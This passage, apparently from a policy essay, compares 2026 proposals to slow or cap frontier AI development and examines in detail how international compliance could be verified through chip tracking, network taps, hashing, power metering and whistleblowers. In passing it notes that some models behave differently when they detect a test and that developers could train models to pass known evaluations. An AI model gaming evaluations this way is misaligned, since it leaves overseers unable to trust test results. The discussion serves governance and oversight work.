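Perplexity is a poor measure of some of the most important recent progress in AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A model could stay above the perplexity threshold and still become much more capable through post-training.

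OpenAI's proposal also relies on agreement between laboratories, with no specific role for governments. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had a similar weakness. OpenAI has at least promised to publish its perplexity figures, which would give competitors and regulators some information about its progress.

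### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. Sanders compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where slowing down isn't enough.

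The permanent ban alone could come too late, because a laboratory might not know that it had built a superintelligence until it had finished training. The pause would address this weakness, but it would end when Congress passed comprehensive rules, even if those rules were weak or researchers had not solved the safety problem. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he opposes slowing AI development.

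The main objection is that the bill wouldn't bind China, which could catch up during an American pause. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing any pause, along with the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to clarify whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If China is his decisive objection, a treaty with good verification could change his mind. If he would refuse even a pause that everyone joined, he and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether companies can make AI safe, and a treaty with China would not settle that.

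### Whether companies would control the regulator

A law that lets officials approve or block AI models gives companies a strong reason to influence those officials. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Le Pogam's argument that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out.

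The second part of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies and so add no costs for an ordinary start-up. It would become a barrier only to newcomers approaching the frontier, where the danger is also greatest. The officials could still become too close to the laboratories, since the laboratories have much of the expertise they need.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research organisation, raise a more serious worry, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. A regulator that approves models one by one could therefore officially approve unsafe work, even if it is sincere and under no improper influence. The simplest protection is to require the company to show that a model is safe, so that an unclear test result counts against approval.

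Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a strong law. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his own proposals one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to an actual bill will be better evidence of whether it supports a strong law than his promise is.

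Two other parts of the proposal would limit the damage if a federal regulator failed. Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that states should generally be free to pass stricter safety laws, and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. States and courts could then still act after a weak federal approval. Outside evaluators could also expose a problem that officials had missed, if they could publish it. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable, but thezvi says that laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

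### Which gap each proposal closes

The proposals cover the gap of layer much better than the gap of jurisdiction.

| Proposal | What it limits before a product exists | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Training runs, chip clusters and research | The United States, China and other members, with pressure on the rest |
| Belfield's institutions | Large training runs without approval | Countries that want imported chips |
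| Chips that cannot train | Future supply of training hardware | Countries whose factories take part, and their customers |
| Amodei's law | Training, internal use and self-improvement | Frontier companies under American law |
| OpenAI's standards | Progress past capability thresholds | Laboratories that agree |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and, for a time, advanced development | Developers under American law |

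An American law could still prepare for an international agreement by producing tested definitions and trained evaluators, and by showing China that Washington was willing to limit its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues also expect a treaty to develop in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Amodei's plan to slow AI development has conflicting aims. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and would protect that lead with chip controls and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures give China more reason to catch up before it accepts a limit.

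The choice of limit also matters for those talks. Two governments could count chips without revealing much about their models, but to check a waiting period they would need to know when a rival laboratory had finished a model and what its staff had used it for since.

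## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that joined one of these agreements would need to check how many advanced chips its rival has, where they are, what they are computing, and whether anyone there is doing banned research. The checks get harder in roughly that order, because a chip is a physical object while a new training method may be only a few lines of code.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published an early scheme for checking compliance with limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the saved weights matched those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

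Later schemes depend less on the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, separate two ways of cheating. A data-centre operator can lie about the work it declares, or it can leave work out, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
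- sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The layers are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to get past all of them. Governments could fairly soon start on the three that rely on people, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheating states could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more research and testing.

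In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after roughly five years of serious effort by governments. They expected rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even then. Their estimate allows for AI becoming harder to monitor, because they assumed that developers would learn to train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms would improve quickly.

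### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors would start by counting chips at the factories. Only a few companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could compare a foundry's production records with the records of its high-bandwidth memory suppliers. Each model of chip uses a known number of memory stacks, so a foundry that under-reported its output would also need its suppliers to falsify their sales records.

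Buyers would then declare where they had installed their chips, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to compare serial numbers. Owners would also have to hand in broken chips, because otherwise they could easily explain a missing chip by claiming it had broken.

Between visits, a trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

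Governments could use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the company that supplies it. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and would be much harder to notice. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the images are less reliable.

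These methods work best for chips that factories have not yet made. Companies already own millions of AI chips, and smugglers have taken an unknown number into China. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful graphics cards for home computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to cover them or limit what they can do. Chinese factories would also have to open their records. They have no reason to do so under American export controls, but might under a treaty that bound both sides.

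### Checking what a data centre computes

Inspectors who have found a data centre still can't tell by looking at it whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. The most developed proposal for finding out uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, updated in April 2026, describes how they could work. Combined with a later check of the computation, the process has five steps:

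1. The operator declares which models, code and data it is using.
2. Taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables.
3. The taps turn each piece of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Any change to the data would change its hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to secret data.
4. The operator stores the original data.
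5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which re-runs that part of the computation and checks that it gives the declared result.

An operator that had secretly trained a model would have traffic that didn't match its declared work. It couldn't invent an innocent explanation afterwards, because the inspectors would already have the hashes.

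Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few records. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in 1,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records the data centre produces, but it rises quickly as the share of falsified records falls. If the operator falsified only one record in 10,000, 3,200 checks would have a 27 per cent chance of detecting it.

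Re-running a computation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round off numbers. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, and a model does billions of such additions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check a company that trains or runs a model for them, therefore accepts any result within a small margin of error. That is reasonable between a customer and a supplier, but a rival state might use the margin to hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case this could be enough to smuggle out a large model within days. They think the best remedy is software that gives exactly the same result every time, which DeepSeek has published for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed.

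Taps are cheapest where a data centre connects to the outside world. Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. They would mainly stop an operator from sending the results of secret work out of the building. To see the work itself, inspectors would also need taps between the chips, where there is far more traffic. Those would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the price, or $20 million to $150 million for the same data centre, and would probably record only a sample.

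As a separate check, inspectors could estimate how much electricity the declared work should use and compare that with power meter readings. A large difference would suggest undeclared work but wouldn't reveal what that work was.

Chips could also keep their own records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue "receipts" showing what data an AI chip had processed and what it had done with them. Inspectors could use the receipts to trace a finished model back through its training. But according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers still need a precise way to describe work spread across many chips and a way to verify that description.

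New features inside chips would also be hard to trust. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have good reason to suspect a monitoring feature designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have as much reason to suspect one designed by Huawei. It would also take several years to make enough new chips to matter. Taps and sensors can be much simpler, so older factories could make them and both sides could inspect them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install them in as little as several months of concentrated work.

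### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A government won't accept these checks if they give its rival the weights of its best model or details of military work. Hashes solve part of the problem, because inspectors can hold millions of them without learning what the data centre computed. The operator still needs to know that a tap isn't secretly sending out other data.

Cankaya and colleagues' design deals with this by splitting the light in an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which contains no processor, gives the operator an exact copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The operator can then calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else has left the building. A gateway also removes places in the traffic where the operator could hide a message. Some of these must be filled with random numbers, and a party that chose the numbers alone could use them as a code, so each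 side commits to a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines the two.

The inspectors must eventually test some of the original data, and Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. The operator would bring in its data, the computers would confirm that it matched the earlier hashes, and an agreed program would test whether it broke the rules. Only the verdict would leave the centre, which is an advantage over using a human inspector, who can't be made to forget a secret. Both governments could also read the program beforehand. But the centre would hold samples of both countries' most valuable work, so it would be an obvious target for other countries' spies.

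The inspecting government has secrets to protect too. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that a developer who knew the exact questions could defeat the purpose of the test by training its model to pass it.

Some of the technology for checking compliance already exists. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, who inspected one another's code and then ran it on data each wanted to keep private. He thinks AI companies and government testers could use this approach widely today. But the participants all wanted the demonstration to work, and Harack warns that confidential computing was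 not designed to resist the United States or China.

Military data centres are the hardest to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues want research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could fit with monitors before an army moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons, so that inspectors visiting the data centres don't see the weapons. Governments could start doing this now, before any treaty exists.

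### What engineers have built so far

Few people are working on these devices. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on the problem full-time and that less than £15 million has been spent on the technology. Milton runs Amodo, a British engineering company that builds such equipment, and he is open about his interest in attracting government support. Even if the true spending were ten times higher, it would be tiny compared with the cost of a single large AI data centre.

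Amodo is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, together with a method for checking a model's answers despite rounding differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot but gives no results.

The American start-up Lucid Computing has designed a more demanding test. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute that will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips in total. The equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing and which model they have loaded. A team at the institute will try to defeat it without showing Lucid its plans beforehand, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

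Lucid's target is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be too loose on its own for a large data centre, because if the error didn't average out, the work of 10,000 chips could go unnoticed in a data centre with 100,000. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved the problem of extending it to 100,000 chips. The project will last 18 months, so if it began in the summer of 2026 it would finish around the start of 2028.

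| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Long use in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a secret AI project |
| Confidential computing | Chips on sale and a demonstration between willing partners | Protection against attack by a great power |
| Network taps | Commercial use, including at the German stock exchange, and Amodo's pilot | Published results from an AI data centre |
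| Re-running a computation | Working software and Amodo's pilot | Tests against a determined cheat |
| Power measurement | Lucid's small testbed | Results, and enough accuracy for a large site |
| Gateway that removes hidden messages | A design and a software simulation | A working device |
| Neutral data centre | A design | A site, and two governments willing to share it |
| New monitoring features in chips | Designs | Agreement on a design and years of production |

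Engineers have shown that many parts of a verification system can work, but nobody has shown that a complete system can catch a state that is trying to cheat. An early treaty would have to rely mostly on chip records, inspectors and intelligence, and add technical checks as they became reliable.

### Checking for banned research

Some treaties would also ban research into more capable AI, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. Scher was the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, but he acknowledges the difficulties openly.

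Compliance would be hard to check mainly because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the technical advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, and a researcher needs a much larger cluster to find out which ones. This gives inspectors a second chance to detect secret research. MIRI's rule would require permitted training runs to use only approved methods, so a secret team that tried its new algorithm on a large, monitored cluster would risk exposure when inspectors reviewed the code. It could avoid this check only by having a large secret cluster as well.

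At known AI companies, researchers would register their plans, and software would scan their code and experiment records for banned work. Governments could also place inspectors in the laboratories permanently, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Another option is to test new models for improvements that the declared training can't explain. Such a test could justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because scientists can't predict a model's abilities precisely and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

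Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for a whistleblower's whole family. Inspectors could follow up with interviews and surprise visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but no country has ever used that right.

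The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. A project with 200 people then has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, while one with ten people has a 10 per cent chance. A state would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the real chance per person could be much lower.

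Automated AI research would be a serious problem for verification. If AI systems could do the work, a government would need little more than a hidden data centre and a few technicians, and inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

Checks on research are also much easier to abuse than chip counts, since a government could use the searches and monitoring software against its opponents. That is a good reason to begin with chips and to restrict research only as much as the limit on computing power requires.

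### The argument that AI can't be verified

Koonin thinks AI is harder to police than any earlier technology. Enrichment plants and nuclear tests leave traces that satellites and other sensors can detect. A biological weapons programme leaves fewer, but the state running it may order unusual DNA, run trials on animals or vaccinate its population before an attack. An AI project, he argues, leaves nothing comparable. The methods are public, a model is a file, and anyone with "a credit card and a cloud account" can start work. Democracies would therefore comply with an agreement in full view, while authoritarian states would comply only if they wanted to.

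Much of this is true of ideas, small experiments and finished models, but much less true of the largest training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, therefore describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing. A large run on rented chips is still visible, because the cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and can be required to report it.

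Koonin also judges AI mostly by what an outsider can see. Harack and colleagues agree that spying and satellite images can't reliably reveal what a rival's chips are computing. Their proposals rely instead on the rival's consent to inspections and monitoring devices, as nuclear inspections do. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a treaty member's refusal as a violation. The other members would then know they could no longer count on its restraint, even if they never learned what it was hiding.

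Koonin says that governments can't verify limits on AI development, and Harack and colleagues agree that governments couldn't do so if a treaty on data centres took effect today. The two sides disagree about whether a few years of work would change this. Harack and colleagues have the better case on large, declared data centres, because the remaining problems there are mostly engineering and cost. Koonin's case is stronger for secret state projects, for which nobody has proposed a technical solution.

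### How much cheating an agreement could survive

No system will catch all hidden work, so governments would have to decide how much they could accept. That depends partly on where the treaty sets its limit. The table is based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for an H100 running all year.

| What inspectors miss | H100s | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One small research cluster | 8 | 1 × 10^23 |
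| 0.1 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips | 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 per cent of the work in the same data centre | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 per cent of a national stock of a million chips | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

A treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, could tolerate hundreds of hidden chips in each country. Inspectors would mainly have to find clusters of about 8,000 chips or more, which could complete a banned run within a year. Baker and colleagues had a similar scale in mind, with thousands of chips working for several months. But a 2 per cent error in counting a million chips could leave 20,000 unaccounted for, more than enough for such a cluster, so chip records would need to be very accurate or inspectors would need other ways to find the missing chips.

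MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce, because about 80 hidden chips could exceed it in a year. Such a violation would not be dangerous in itself, since companies have already trained far larger models. The low limit gives governments a margin of safety, because a violator would have to exceed it many times over to build anything new. That margin would shrink as researchers working in secret found better algorithms.

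Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, an improvement in algorithms that now takes a year would take between ten and a hundred years. Scher calls his figure speculative, and it would be far too optimistic if AI systems could replace the missing researchers.

How much cheating a government can tolerate also depends on what it fears. A government that mainly fears falling behind can accept some hidden work as long as it can catch up after discovering it. If a rival secretly used 100 chips for a year, a country with 100,000 similar chips could do the same computing in about nine hours. If the rival had used 10,000 chips, it would take about five weeks. A government could therefore tolerate more cheating if it kept its own chips and staff ready to resume work, although this readiness would make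 it easier for either side to abandon the treaty.

Catching up would not help a government that mainly fears losing control of a superintelligence, because the first one anyone built could cause the disaster. That government needs inspectors to find a secret project before it succeeds. With today's algorithms, they would probably have enough time to find one that used a few hundred chips. An agreement would be most likely to fail if a state had both thousands of untracked chips and AI systems that could do the research, because the state could then make rapid progress with very few people who might reveal the project.
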